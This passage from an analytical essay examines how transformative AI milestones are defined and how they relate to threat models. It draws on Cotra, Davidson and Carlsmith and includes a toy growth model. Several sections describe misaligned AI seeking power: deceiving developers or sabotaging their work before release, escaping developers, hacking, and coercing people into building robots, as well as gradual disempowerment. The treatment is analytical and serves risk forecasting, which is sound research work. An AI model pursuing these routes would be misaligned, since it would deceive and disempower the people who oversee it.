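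The occupation forecasts also look unstable, since the date moved from 2164 to 2116 between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The newest figures are a poor guide to what people at the leading AI companies expect, because the answers were more than 18 months old on publication, only about 10% of the researchers invited replied, and the authors think those companies are probably under-represented. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* pools the two questions from the 2023 survey and reports that the median expert thinks full automation is 20% likely to be feasible by 2048 and 80% likely by 2103. This pooled range hides how much the forecasts depend on which question a respondent saw.

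This is awkward for the capability view. Leaving out adoption was supposed to make the milestone clearer, but two descriptions of nearly the same ability still produced dates half a century apart.

Forecasters can do better by estimating ability and adoption separately. In *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander gives a 50% chance that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2034. He also gives a 50% chance that what he calls the diffusion gap, the further time until AI actually does half of those jobs, will be under ten years. A reader who expects drop-in workers, AI systems that can take over a job as it stands, can shorten the second estimate without changing the first.

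### Which abilities belong on the list

The main objection to defining a milestone by capability alone is that someone has to choose the capabilities, and that choice depends on a view of the world. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) argues that every definition of AGI rests on assumptions about what some group of people values. Its example is "Levels of AGI", by Morris and colleagues, which offers one common language for comparing models, assessing risks and measuring progress, although the best standard for assessing risk may not be the best for measuring progress. "Levels of AGI" also leaves physical tasks out of its requirements, a choice that *Unsocial Intelligence* describes as unexplained. "Levels of AGI" does note that robotics lags behind other abilities and that most definitions concentrate on mental tasks, but neither fact shows that physical ability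 is unimportant.

This is a practical problem for a threat model, which has to list the capabilities an AI would need to cause harm. For an attack on the electricity grid, the list should include hacking if operators run the grid through networked computers. If engineers throw the switches by hand, the AI might need to control robots or persuade the engineers. Examining the AI cannot show which list is right, because that depends on how the grid is run.

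Defenders of the capability view can accept all of this and still keep their definition. They can choose the abilities based on assumptions about the world, state those assumptions in the threat model, and then test systems against the fixed list. Engineers similarly choose a bridge's test load by looking at the lorries on the road, but whether the bridge can carry forty tonnes doesn't change when traffic does. *Superintelligence Strategy* chose its three dangerous capabilities in roughly this way, based on what would threaten national security. With a fixed list, people who disagree about adoption can accept the same test result and argue about the rest of the threat model separately.

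Under this reply, the list can still go out of date. If a country replaced its hand-operated switches with networked ones, an AI system that had posed little threat to its grid could become dangerous with no change in its abilities or test scores. Somebody would have to notice and revise the list. A definition can guard against this by specifying the state of the world it assumes, as the philosopher Joe Carlsmith does with a clause about "today's world", but then it no longer defines the milestone by capability alone.

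## The case for stating effects in a specified world

When a definition specifies the world it assumes, called its reference world, people can judge a system by the effects it would have there. They don't have to wait for those effects to occur in the actual world. Carmakers measure fuel consumption in a similar way, by putting every model through the same standard test. A buyer who lives on a mountain will use more fuel than the figure on the label, but she can still compare two cars, and the figure doesn't change when her town resurfaces a road.

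For the office software in Countries A and B, the milestone might be "would transform office work within five years, given Country A's laws and power supply as they stood in 2026". The software meets that milestone on the same day in both countries, and a later change to either country's licensing laws can't undo it. Unlike a test score, the milestone still describes a change in office work.

Three researchers at Open Philanthropy have tried to write definitions of this kind. Ajeya Cotra measures the effect by economic growth, Tom Davidson by the work that AI could take over, and Joe Carlsmith by power. Each specifies part of the reference world and leaves the reader to fill in the rest.

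### Growth, if people use the software wherever it pays

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), a draft report on when transformative AI might arrive, uses economic growth to quantify Karnofsky's comparison with the industrial revolution. World output grew by roughly 0.1% a year before 1700 and roughly 1% a year after 1850, a tenfold acceleration. The report therefore counts software as transformative if it would make the world economy grow ten times as fast, assuming that people use it everywhere it would be profitable. The economy now grows by about 2–3% a year, so the threshold is 20–30% a year.

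This is a very high bar. At 20% a year, the world economy more than doubles in four years (1.2⁴ ≈ 2.07). At 2–3%, it grows by only 8–13% over the same period. On the podcast AXRP in 2021, Cotra described the threshold as the economy doubling every two and a half years, instead of about every 25 years as it does now.

Cotra's threshold of 20–30% annual growth is high because she copies the ratio by which the industrial revolution sped up growth, which was about tenfold. The industrial revolution added only about 0.9 percentage points to annual growth, and adding that to today's rate would give less than 4%. A threshold defined by a ratio also depends on the starting rate. If weaker AI had already raised growth to 6% a year, "ten times as fast" would mean 60%. Cotra's figures start from the growth rate when she wrote, so it seems best to treat 20–30% as fixed.

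The assumption about profitable use removes adoption lag from the definition. Software can be transformative even if no manager adopts it, as long as growth would take off if they did. On AXRP, Cotra describes a model that would double the world economy within a couple of years, and keep accelerating its growth, if someone "dropped it into the world today". In *Ajeya Cotra on Forecasting Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, a 2022 podcast episode from the Future of Life Institute, she describes systems "capable of causing" the acceleration. Her definition measures a system's potential by the effect it would have.

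She also told AXRP that a virtual worker would be transformative if it could do remote work about as well, as cheaply and as quickly as a person. Such a worker might not be strictly necessary, since a model could make up for gaps by being superhuman elsewhere. Because a remote worker can't do physical work itself, her claim that one would suffice assumes that AI working through a screen could get enough physical things built to sustain that growth. She concedes that the definition isn't concrete, and says that she and her colleagues use more specific pictures when they think about strategy.

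### Tasks that firms could hand over within a year

Davidson (2023), in a report for Open Philanthropy, estimates how quickly AI will go from being hugely useful to being able to replace all human mental work. His main measure is the time between AI that could "readily automate" 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate 100% of them. The median in his simulations is about three years. These percentages mean little without a definition of a task and a way to count tasks, so he defines nearly every word.

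A cognitive task is any part of a job that a person could in principle do remotely, or that the human brain does. For a plumber, this includes looking at the leak, choosing a plan and deciding what to do from one second to the next. The definition leaves out purely physical labour, so the milestone doesn't require robots.

He then weights each task by its economic value in 2020, which the full *Takeoff speeds report* calculates from pay:

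weight of a task = total pay people earn while doing it ÷ total pay people earn

Suppose an economy has only two workers, a lawyer paid $100 an hour and a clerk paid $20, who each work 40 hours a week. The lawyer spends 10 hours writing letters and the clerk spends 30. Letters take up half of all working hours but account for only $1,600 of the $4,800 in pay, so their weight is one third. If the lawyer were paid $50 an hour instead, the weight would be 39%, even though neither the letters nor any AI's ability to write them had changed. Fixing the weights at their 2020 values prevents wage changes from shifting them in this way.

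"Readily" means two conditions are met. It must be profitable for organisations to do the engineering and reorganise the work so that AI can do the task in practice, and they must be able to finish within a year if they make it a priority. The second condition limits what Davidson calls the necessary deployment lag. The actual lag can be much longer, because most organisations have other priorities.

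Finally, he separates performing a task from automating it. AI can perform a task if a single copy can do it. To automate the task, people must also be able to run enough copies to replace everyone who does it. If people write a billion emails a day, one system that writes excellent emails performs the task, but automating it takes enough copies to write more than a billion a day. The number of copies needed can also grow, because people who no longer write emails may spend the time coding, and replacing them there takes more copies. In his simulations, the distinction shifts the dates by less than a year because computing power for running copies is rarely the bottleneck. It could matter far more in a world short of chips or electricity.

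World output was about $100 trillion a year and roughly half of it went to labour, so the 20% starting point represents work worth about $10 trillion a year. Davidson admits that the choice of 20% is fairly arbitrary. A few isolated successes such as driverless cars could account for 5%, and by 50% the world might already be unrecognisable.

All of this describes what he calls capabilities takeoff. He thinks impact takeoff, the time AI takes to go from a significant to a transformative effect on the real world, is probably more important, but it's harder to forecast because regulation, safety concerns and scarce equipment can all hold AI back. He warns against mixing the two. If someone measures from when AI *actually* adds $10 trillion a year to when AI *could* kill everyone, he expects the gap to be many years shorter than his model predicts, and plausibly negative.

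### Power in today's world

The threat model in Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) has six premises, the first of which is that people will be able to build the dangerous kind of system at a feasible cost. One defining property of such a system is "advanced capability", which means that it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that, when done at an advanced level, "grant significant power in today's world". The system should be able to automate those tasks more or less fully. Carlsmith's examples of such tasks are scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and business, military or political strategy.

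He explains in a footnote why he doesn't use the term "transformative AI". An AI that disempowered everyone would certainly have transformed the world, but he is trying to forecast that transformation, so it is "the result, not the cause". A prerequisite that includes the disaster can't be used to predict it.

Carlsmith's definition depends on the state of the world through its choice of tasks. He asks which abilities give power in the world as it stands, and then looks only at whether the system has them, whereas Cotra and Davidson imagine firms using the system and ask how much would change. He acknowledges that his standard is imprecise, and that the power a given ability brings "can shift dramatically as the social and technological landscape changes". For example, a system that can hack better than any human would gain a great deal of power from that ability if people still defended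 networks by hand, but much less if every bank and ministry had an equally good system on defence.

Carlsmith would rather set the threshold too low and include some systems that might not be very threatening by themselves. He hasn't found a threshold that is both necessary and sufficient for the danger, and doubts that one exists. For readers who want more precision, he suggests machines that can do roughly any task better and more cheaply than people, though he doesn't think the danger requires that much capability. This alternative depends on cost but doesn't specify a date, so it is again unclear whose prices apply.

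### What dates, profits and deadlines leave open

These definitions most often specify a reference world by giving a date. Karnofsky's more detailed definition refers to the jobs of 2016, Davidson uses the pay of 2020, and Carlsmith's "today" was in 2021. But each date applies to only one part of the world. Davidson's date fixes how much each task counts, while the firms that adopt AI and the chips they run it on are those of whatever year the AI arrives. He also grants that the economy has no fixed list of tasks. AI could in principle do everything people were paid for in 2020 while many people earn their living from work that nobody did then. "Today" is also ambiguous, because a reader in 2026 could apply Carlsmith's test to the world of 2021 or of 2026, and the two may give different lists of tasks.

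Cotra and Davidson also rely on profit, which is ambiguous when a use of AI is illegal. Suppose AI could approve loans at a tenth of the cost of a human, but the law forbids it. If the reference world includes the law, this use is unprofitable because the fines would exceed the savings, and a system could fail Cotra's test merely because many governments had banned it. If the reference world leaves the law out, the use counts as profitable despite being illegal, and the system passes. Davidson probably intends something like the second reading, since he treats regulation as a reason why impact might lag behind capability, but his definition of "readily" doesn't settle it.

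There is also no clean way to exclude the effects of law. Country B allows AI to draft a loan decision if a licensed person checks it. The checker's pay adds to the cost of every loan, so the rule affects profit even on the second reading, although it doesn't ban anything.

A definition that requires AI to be profitable must also specify where, and whether at prices before or after widespread adoption. AI that costs $10 an hour to run would save money where clerks earn $30 an hour, but not where they earn $3. Davidson sets cost aside on the grounds that computing is already cheap. When he wrote, ten chips, rented for about $1 an hour each, could do roughly as many calculations per second as a standard estimate for the human brain. In a footnote to the *Takeoff speeds report*, he adds that heavy demand could push chip prices back up, and that the first AI able to do a valuable task might be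 very expensive to run. Both caveats matter for Cotra's definition, which is based on a scenario where people use the software everywhere at once. The first million copies might be profitable at today's chip, power and labour prices, but by the billionth, chips and electricity would be more expensive and the wages of competing workers would have fallen.

Davidson's one-year allowance has a similar gap. It covers engineering and changes to how people work, but he doesn't say whether a hospital can "readily" hand over the task if retraining its staff would take six months and getting a regulator's approval would take three years.

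A time limit also determines how much the physical world can change, and so how many robots the definition assumes. In a year a firm can buy robots that are already on sale, but it can't wait for a new industry to build better ones. Cotra sets no explicit limit, though her remark about doubling within a couple of years suggests a short one. Without a limit, much weaker software might qualify, because it could spend decades helping people design robots and power stations before growth picked up.

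In Davidson's growth model, unlimited mental work raises world output only about fourfold if physical capital and technology stay fixed. An economy growing at 20–30% a year would reach that limit in five to eight years. A brief burst of growth could therefore meet Cotra's threshold with today's machines, but sustaining that growth requires AI or people to build more machines or invent better ones.

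### Whether computers already qualify

The older wording defines transformative AI as AI that "precipitates" a transition comparable to the industrial revolution. Critics object that ordinary software may already have done this. The world economy grew almost threefold between 1760 and 1840 and about thirtyfold between 1940 and 2020, and much of the later growth could not have happened without software. Software was only one of several causes, but so was any single invention of the industrial revolution, and the definition does not specify how much of the transition AI must cause.

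Cotra's version avoids most of this problem by measuring acceleration instead of size. World output doubled in the 31 years to 1940 and in the 19 years to 2019, according to historical data in the *Takeoff speeds report*. That isn't close to the tenfold acceleration she requires, so computers haven't met her threshold.

Specifying a reference world still doesn't settle whether to credit the software with an effect. Suppose growth rises tenfold while software's share of the economy stays the same. Comparing the reference world with and without the software could show that growth takes off only with it, but the same test would also count electricity, and any other complementary input the growth requires, as a cause.

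A more serious objection is that the growth definition leaves out much of what people fear. Even if annual growth never came near 20%, AI could come to run everything and lock in values that nobody would have chosen. This could happen in a world economy that grew by just 1% a year for 150 years, ending up about 4.4 times its present size.

Defenders reply that the growth figure was only a rough guide. Cotra acknowledges in a footnote that AI could be transformative without the growth pattern she describes. Defenders admit that the concept is too vague for professional forecasters to use, but they think that most people can see what it refers to and that nobody has found a better way to refer to it. This answer is good enough for a funder who wants to know whether something enormous might happen within 20 years. It is less satisfying when the growth definition serves as a prerequisite, because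 the slow scenario could then end in catastrophe before the prerequisite is met. Carlsmith's definition works better in that case, since a system can gain power in an economy that is barely growing.

### What a fixed reference world achieves

If a definition described its reference world completely, whether a system had reached the milestone would depend only on the system. None of these three definitions comes close to doing that. Readers who assume different laws, prices and robots will still disagree about the same software, but they can now identify the assumption they disagree on, such as whether the ban on AI loans stays in force.

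Even with a complete description of the reference world, people would still have to estimate the effect, because nobody can rerun 2020 with a new system in it. Their estimates differ enormously. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Cotra discusses what the programme calls a "1,000-fold disagreement" about AI's effect on economic growth. She thinks much of the dispute over AI comes from different views of how far AGI would speed up science, technology and manufacturing. Two people could accept the same test scores and the same reference world, yet one could expect growth of 3% a year and the other 30%.

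Cotra's milestone of a self-sufficient AI population avoids several of these problems because its reference world is one where everyone has died. The definition doesn't have to specify wages, licences or how willing managers are to adopt AI. Robots and power stations become part of the milestone, because the AI population has to include them. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) thinks that AI could plausibly reach this milestone within 5–10 years.

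The drawback of this milestone is that it comes late. In the Asterisk debate, Cotra says that weaker versions will probably be more useful to policymakers, such as ones based on how many people a given AI population needs to keep it going, and whether those people must be experts or could simply follow the AI's instructions. Each weaker version puts some people back into the reference world, so its definition must also specify what those people are willing and allowed to do.

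Anyone who fixes a reference world must also decide whether to update it. If the date stays at 2020, researchers can compare a system built this year with one built in five years, but the comparison describes a world that no longer exists. If they move the date forward every year, the milestone stays relevant, but a new law or robot factory can change whether the same software meets it. A reference world therefore removes the dependence on outside conditions only while its date stays fixed. It is still an improvement over "transformative AI" with no world attached, because a reader who sees "2020 wages" or "today's world" in a definition knows which conditions to check for changes.

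## The same system in different worlds, and what that does to a threat model

How much a definition gains from fixing its reference world depends on how far one system's effects can vary from world to world. A toy model of an economy gives some idea. It is illustrative, with invented numbers. Output *Y* comes from cognitive work *C* and physical work *P*, both of which start at 1:

*Y* = 1 ÷ (0.5/*C* + 0.5/*P*)

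Suppose each of a builder's jobs takes four hours of planning and four hours of building. The two terms in brackets stand for the planning time and the building time, and output is one divided by their sum. If AI makes planning 1,000 times faster, the planning takes about 14 seconds, but the building still takes four hours. The builder finishes almost twice as many jobs, and even instant planning would only double the number.

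Economists describe this limit with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Here the elasticity is 0.5, so when cognitive work becomes 1% cheaper relative to physical work, firms use about 0.5% more of it relative to physical work and spend a smaller share of their money on it. Whenever the elasticity is below 1, the scarcer input limits output. With an elasticity of 1, a thousandfold increase in cognitive work would multiply output by about 32, and if the two inputs were perfect substitutes, by about 500.

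Some economists use similar models. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) combines physical capital, including robots and computers, with cognitive work from people or AI, and sets the elasticity between the two below 1. *(Artificial) Intelligence saturation and the future of work*, a Brookings working paper, also separates the fast growth of AI from the slower growth of physical capital and labour. Its central idea is intelligence saturation. Penn Today, the University of Pennsylvania's news site, explains this as extra intelligence bringing smaller and smaller benefits while physical inputs stay constant.

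### One system, five growth rates

Suppose AI multiplies cognitive work by 1,000. If physical work stays the same, output roughly doubles. If robots also multiply physical work by ten, output rises to about 19.8 times its original level. The robots alone would have raised it to only 1.8 times that level.

The growth rate also depends on how many years the change takes, and therefore on adoption speed. If output reaches *Y* after *T* years, average annual growth is *Y*^(1/*T*) − 1. The comparison below uses a threshold of 20% a year, the lower end of Cotra's definition of transformative AI.

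| Physical work | Years the change takes | Final output | Average growth per year | Meets 20%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 2.5 | 2.0 | 32% | Yes, briefly |
| Unchanged | 10 | 2.0 | 7% | No |
| Unchanged | 30 | 2.0 | 2% | No |
| Up tenfold | 10 | 19.8 | 35% | Yes |
| Up tenfold | 30 | 19.8 | 10% | No |

The AI is identical in all five rows. Robots and adoption speed alone determine whether it counts as transformative.

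When the change takes 2.5 years and physical work stays the same, growth stays above the threshold only until output has doubled. After that, another thousandfold increase in cognitive work would add just 0.1% to output. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) distinguishes a level effect, a one-time rise in output, from a growth effect, which changes how fast output keeps growing. This case would meet a definition that requires a single year of growth above 20%, but not Cotra's spoken version, in which growth keeps accelerating.

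Once cognitive work is abundant, output in the model is roughly 2*P*, so the economy can grow only as fast as physical work does. Even in the tenfold cases, growth stops when the number of robots stops increasing.

How much an electricity shortage holds AI back depends on how much physical work robots can do. Suppose a shortage lets AI multiply cognitive work by only ten instead of 1,000. Without extra robots, output falls only slightly, from 2.0 to 1.8. If robots multiply physical work by ten, the same shortage cuts output from 19.8 to 10.

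The results are also sensitive to the elasticity. *Explosive growth from AI automation* cites a plausible range of 0.45 to 0.87 for the elasticity between capital and labour in the United States. At 0.45, a thousandfold increase in cognitive work with no extra physical work would raise output to about 1.8 times its starting level, or 6% a year over ten years. At 0.87, it would raise output to about 13 times its starting level, or 30% a year, which passes the threshold with no new robots. Capital and labour aren't the same pair as physical and cognitive work, so we can't use this range to settle which figure is right. Holding physical work fixed is a strong assumption too. If displaced office workers took manual jobs and doubled the amount of physical work, output would reach about 4 times its starting level. The model therefore can't predict whether AI will be transformative.

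### When the milestone can serve as a prerequisite

Any AI catastrophe requires certain abilities in the system and certain inputs outside it. A milestone defined by impact is a prerequisite for a catastrophe only if the catastrophe requires every outside input that the milestone requires. If the milestone requires robots and the catastrophe doesn't, for example, the catastrophe could happen in a world without robots, where the milestone can't be met. The milestone's effect must also take no longer to appear than the catastrophe does, or the catastrophe could come first even with every input in place.

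These conditions only keep the milestone from coming too late. It could still come decades too early if the harm required much that the milestone did not. An impact-defined milestone therefore works well as a prerequisite when the harm needs the same inputs and follows with similar lags. A banking collapse caused by AI lending nearly fits this description.

When the inputs or lags differ, a dangerous system can fail to meet the milestone. In the toy model, if physical work is unchanged and the economy takes 30 years to adopt the AI, growth is 2% a year, which most people would consider normal. The same AI might still be able to break into any bank in the world, and a shortage of robots wouldn't prevent it.

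*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) argues that the bottlenecks that delay AI's benefits may even speed up its risks. Growth accelerates only once AI has automated the vast majority of the "weak links", the tasks that hold back everything else. But because so much depends on each weak link, damaging just one can do great harm. Jones's example is someone using AI that is superhuman at software engineering to hack the financial system or a virology lab.

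The toy model has the same asymmetry. Multiplying cognitive work by 1,000 only doubles output, but an attack that then destroyed 90% of physical work would cut output by 90%, and no amount of extra cognitive work would make up for it. A low elasticity therefore slows economic change but also makes sabotage more damaging.

Conversely, a harmless system can meet the milestone. Carlsmith points out that many tasks, such as translating languages or classifying proteins, don't seem to require an AI that makes plans or understands what power would let it do. Factories may also get more from specialised machines than from general ones. Suppose systems like these run the economy with ten times the physical work, and growth reaches 35% a year. AI would have met the milestone, but a threat model about power-seeking AI wouldn't apply if none of the systems had goals that power would serve.

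The systems are harmless only under that threat model. A protein model with no goals of its own might still help someone design a virus.

A brief burst of growth causes a further problem, because growth can fall back below the milestone. If a government tightened security when growth passed 20% and relaxed it when growth dropped below that, security would be relaxed even though the AI could still do everything it could before.

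### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's threat model is about an existential catastrophe by 2070 from AI that seeks power in ways nobody intended. The systems have the advanced capability that he defines in terms of power in today's world. They also make plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world that is good enough to represent what gaining power would do for them. He breaks the argument into six premises and gives each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true. He doesn't assign outside conditions to each premise, but his discussion suggests roughly these:

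| Premise | Probability | Outside conditions that affect it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | Cost of chips and electricity |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | Profit, competition, regulation |
| 3. It is much harder to build systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | Competitive pressure, legal liability |
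| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | How widely people deploy them and what they give them access to |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | Automated factories and weapons, human labour, defences |
| 6. That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | Few or none |

Multiplying the probabilities of the six premises gives about 5%. Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10% in 2022. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to 40%. He asks readers not to rely too heavily on the numbers, so the structure of the argument is probably more useful than the estimates.

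Carlsmith's first premise covers only whether people can build the systems. He treats deployment, when a system leaves the laboratory and gains real-world influence, as a later step. He also tells readers that they can focus on a different milestone of AI progress. If a reader replaces the first premise with "transformative AI arrives", meaning that AI has already changed the world, then the first premise includes deployment. The later premises then discount a second time for the chance that deployment never happens.

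The mistake is easier to see in a shorter argument with invented numbers. Suppose there is an 80% chance that people build capable AI, a 50% chance that they then deploy it widely, and a 10% chance that wide deployment leads to catastrophe.

- Starting from capability: 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.04
- Starting from impact, with deployment counted twice: 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.02

The 0.4 in the lower line is the chance that AI is both capable and widely deployed (0.8 × 0.5). Once that has happened, deployment is certain, so the middle number should be 1, and the answer is 0.04 again. The error is keeping a number that made sense only while deployment was in doubt, not multiplying conditional probabilities. Carlsmith warns of a related bias in arguments with many steps, where people struggle to imagine the earlier premises being true and so treat the premises as less correlated than they are.

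The reverse mistake is to leave out deployment. Someone might take an author's 10% estimate of the risk in a world AI has already transformed and multiply it by an 80% forecast that capable AI will exist. The result is 8%, twice the right answer.

Borrowing a forecast is sometimes reasonable. Carlsmith mentions Cotra's model, which gives more than a 65% chance of transformative AI by 2070, when he discusses his first premise. Her definition sets adoption lag aside, so her figure isn't lowered to account for it. The same figure would fit his premise poorly if the forecaster had meant growth that had actually happened.

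Even the corrected calculation omits catastrophes that don't need wide deployment. In the example, there is a 40% chance that capable AI exists but nobody deploys it widely. If that AI had a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe anyway, that would add 0.008 and bring the total to 0.048. Carlsmith acknowledges a similar gap in his own argument, and treats his estimate as a lower bound partly because a system might escape from its developers without anyone choosing to deploy it.

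### Which inputs each threat needs

Carlsmith lists many ways a misaligned system might gain power, including hacking, stealing money, paying or persuading people, and taking over automated infrastructure. These methods differ greatly in the outside conditions they require. The entries below are rough judgments based partly on his list. "Sabotage inside a laboratory" means an AI system deceives its developers or corrupts their work before release.

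| Threat | Robots | Energy | Regulation | Adoption speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Not needed | Enough to run the attacking copies, perhaps on stolen computers | The attacker needs no permission, but security rules can strengthen defences | Not needed, though more automated targets mean more damage |
| Persuasion | Not needed | Modest | Rules on AI in politics or advertising may help | Helps if people already rely on AI for advice |
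| Engineered pathogens | Not needed if people do the laboratory work | Modest | Controls on materials and laboratories matter | Access by one group may be enough |
| Sabotage inside a laboratory | Not needed | The developer's own computers | Rules on public release come too late, but rules on internal security may help | Use inside one company is enough |
| Takeover that outlasts human labour | Essential, unless AI finds another physical technology | Essential, including repair and new supply | Permits could slow the build-up | Deep automation of mines, power and chip-making |
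| Gradual disempowerment | Needed to replace manual workers | Large | Can slow the replacement of people or speed it up | Adoption is the route to harm |

Sustained growth of 20% a year requires robots, energy, regulatory approval and wide adoption, so it is a reasonable milestone for a takeover that could continue without human labour. It is a poor one for the four threats listed above, because each of them could become possible even if the growth milestone went unmet for decades.

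People can do some of the physical work that an AI system would otherwise need robots for. Carlsmith suggests that a system might get people to do it by paying, persuading or threatening them. A system without robots could hire someone to carry out an experiment without that person knowing its purpose.

How far this can go depends on how many people the AI requires. In the debate in Asterisk, Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI systems takes tens of millions of people. She can imagine thousands being enough one day, with millions of robots doing the rest, and at that point a small number of coerced or willing helpers would become a serious concern. Lee doubts that the number could fall so low, because a modern economy needs people in many separate places, such as a particular mine in Chile.

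AI would need to be self-sufficient before it could kill everyone and survive, but Cotra accepts that it might get there partly by manipulating or coercing people into building what it needs, perhaps in secret. A threat model can therefore require robots for its last step but not its first. Precautions introduced only once the robots exist could miss the period when the AI still depends on people who could refuse to help.

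### Adoption as the route to harm

An impact-defined milestone suits gradual disempowerment better than any other threat. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how humans could lose influence without a sudden jump in AI ability or an AI plotting to seize power. They argue that economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well partly because they needed people to function.

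In the United States, about 60% of GDP pays for labour and about 70% is consumer spending, so firms depend on people both as workers and as customers. Governments depend on people for taxes and for soldiers, who might refuse an order. People also have influence through voting, strikes and boycotts, but much of their influence comes from being needed. If AI does the work instead, that influence weakens even if people keep all their rights. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that live on oil revenue, which need less from their citizens and so can be less responsive to them.

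They expect competition to drive adoption. A company that insists on close human oversight may lose to one that lets AI make faster decisions, and a state that keeps people in charge of its defence may fall behind a rival. Employers must pay taxes and meet safety standards for human workers, but they have few equivalent obligations when they use AI. People may also stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which makes replacing them easier. Each decision to adopt AI could make sense for whoever makes it, and every AI system could do exactly what its user asked.

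Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people remain wealthy, perhaps through government payments or shares in companies, but have less and less say over the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) maps a similar path from capable AI to widespread use, then to job losses, and finally to people being unable to afford what they need to survive.

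A licensing law that keeps people in their jobs slows adoption, which delays gradual disempowerment even though it doesn't stop a hacker. Gradual disempowerment requires wide adoption, so a government concerned about it would be right to watch a milestone based on adoption.

Economic growth is still a poor measure of that milestone. Kulveit and colleagues warn that rapid growth could hide the loss of human influence, because the usual economic measures would look healthy. They suggest tracking AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital, along with the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes. Those figures could rise steeply even if the economy grew at 2% a year.

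This threat centres on decisions and institutions, but its economic part also depends on robots. In the toy model with unchanged physical work, cognitive work would earn only about 0.1% of total income if each input were paid according to what an extra unit of it adds to output. The rest would go to physical work. Machine owners would take part of that, but manual workers would be scarce and probably well paid, so labour's share of income would be unlikely to fall toward zero until robots replaced them too. People could still lose influence over politics and culture much sooner, because most work in those areas is cognitive.

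Regulation can also make things worse. If AI took most jobs, a government might tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues point out that citizens would then depend on the state, which would no longer need their taxes. This could weaken citizens' influence over government.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, notes that accounts like this one assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while people were still necessary for many tasks, the loss of influence might stall too.

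People would also have a long time to notice what was happening. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* places much of the risk management after the AI exists, in how society uses it and whether people's needs are met. Kulveit and colleagues reply that companies gaining from AI would use their wealth to influence policy and public opinion, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop the process. They make a good case that these pressures exist, but they don't estimate how strong the pressures would be compared with resistance from people who could still vote.

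### How forecasters who agree about AI can disagree about dates

Two forecasters can expect the same AI and still date transformative AI 20 years apart. Suppose both expect AI in 2030 that multiplies cognitive work by 1,000. The first thinks robots will then raise physical work tenfold over the next ten years. In the toy model, growth averages 35% a year and transformative AI arrives in the 2030s. The second thinks the economy will take 20 years to absorb the AI, with physical work unchanged until 2050 and then rising tenfold over ten years. Growth then averages about 3.5% a year until 2050 and 26% over the following decade, so transformative AI arrives in the 2050s.

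Cotra and Lee's disagreement is close to a real example. Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population is more likely than not within ten years. Lee's median is 50 years, with less than a 10% chance within 20 years and a 10–20% chance that it never happens. Yet, by Cotra's account, he had written that he wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary cognitive abilities within ten years, but that he expected it to lack the physical bodies. He thinks that even after someone builds a robot with all the abilities of a human body, it could take another 10 to 20 years to make enough cheap and reliable ones.

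Their disagreement is partly about the outside world and partly about what AI will be able to do. Cotra suspects that software limits today's robots more than their bodies do, and she takes seriously the possibility that superintelligent AI would invent some other physical technology, such as microscopic machines that copy themselves. She also thinks it's useful that her milestone depends on deployment, because Planned Obsolescence readers who reject her forecast then have to say whether they doubt AI's abilities or the speed of automation.

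*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes much of the wider dispute about growth to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks. In a model by the economists Jones and Tonetti, for instance, faster growth adds only 4% to output by 2040.

People can also agree on a date while meaning different milestones. In her interview with 80,000 Hours, Cotra describes panellists who expected that within five years AI would be able to do everything the best human experts can, but that it would create more jobs than it destroyed over the following decade. When she asked about the tension, they fell back on questions about what "AGI" means and suggested it more or less existed already.

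How much such disagreements matter to a threat model depends on which outside inputs the harm requires. The gap between Cotra's forecast and Lee's matters a great deal if the threat is a takeover that continues without human labour, because robots have to be in place first. It matters much less for an AI that can hack the financial system, so someone who accepted Lee's 50 years for robots could still have reason to secure the banks now.

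## Robots and electric power

Lee's forecast that robots will take a long time to arrive is reassuring only if AI can't become dangerous without them and can't speed up their arrival. People dispute both conditions. Economists who study bottlenecks have explained in detail how missing physical inputs hold back growth, but most of them say much less about danger.

William Baumol observed in 1967 that industries with fast-rising productivity, such as farming, often shrink as a share of the economy while slower ones take up more of it. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, apply his observation to AI. Growth may depend on whatever remains "essential and yet hard to improve", however good machines become at some kinds of work.

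### Weak links

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, put numbers on this idea. In their model an economy has a fixed set of tasks, and firms give each task to machines or to people, whichever is cheaper. Within a task, a machine can replace a person completely. Between tasks there is little room for replacement, and they set the elasticity of substitution at 0.3, lower than the 0.5 in the builder example. If machines then became infinitely productive at some of the tasks, output would rise by this factor:

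gain = (1 ÷ (1 − *s*))^(*σ* ÷ (1 − *σ*))

Here *s* is the share of GDP that currently pays for those tasks and *σ* is the elasticity. Software accounts for about 2% of American GDP, so unlimited software would raise GDP by about 2% at an elasticity of 0.5, and by less than 1% at 0.3. Jones and Tonetti also consider a case in which AI takes over more than half of all paid labour, about a third of GDP, as a stand-in for everything a remote worker could do. Infinite productivity in that third would raise GDP by 18%.

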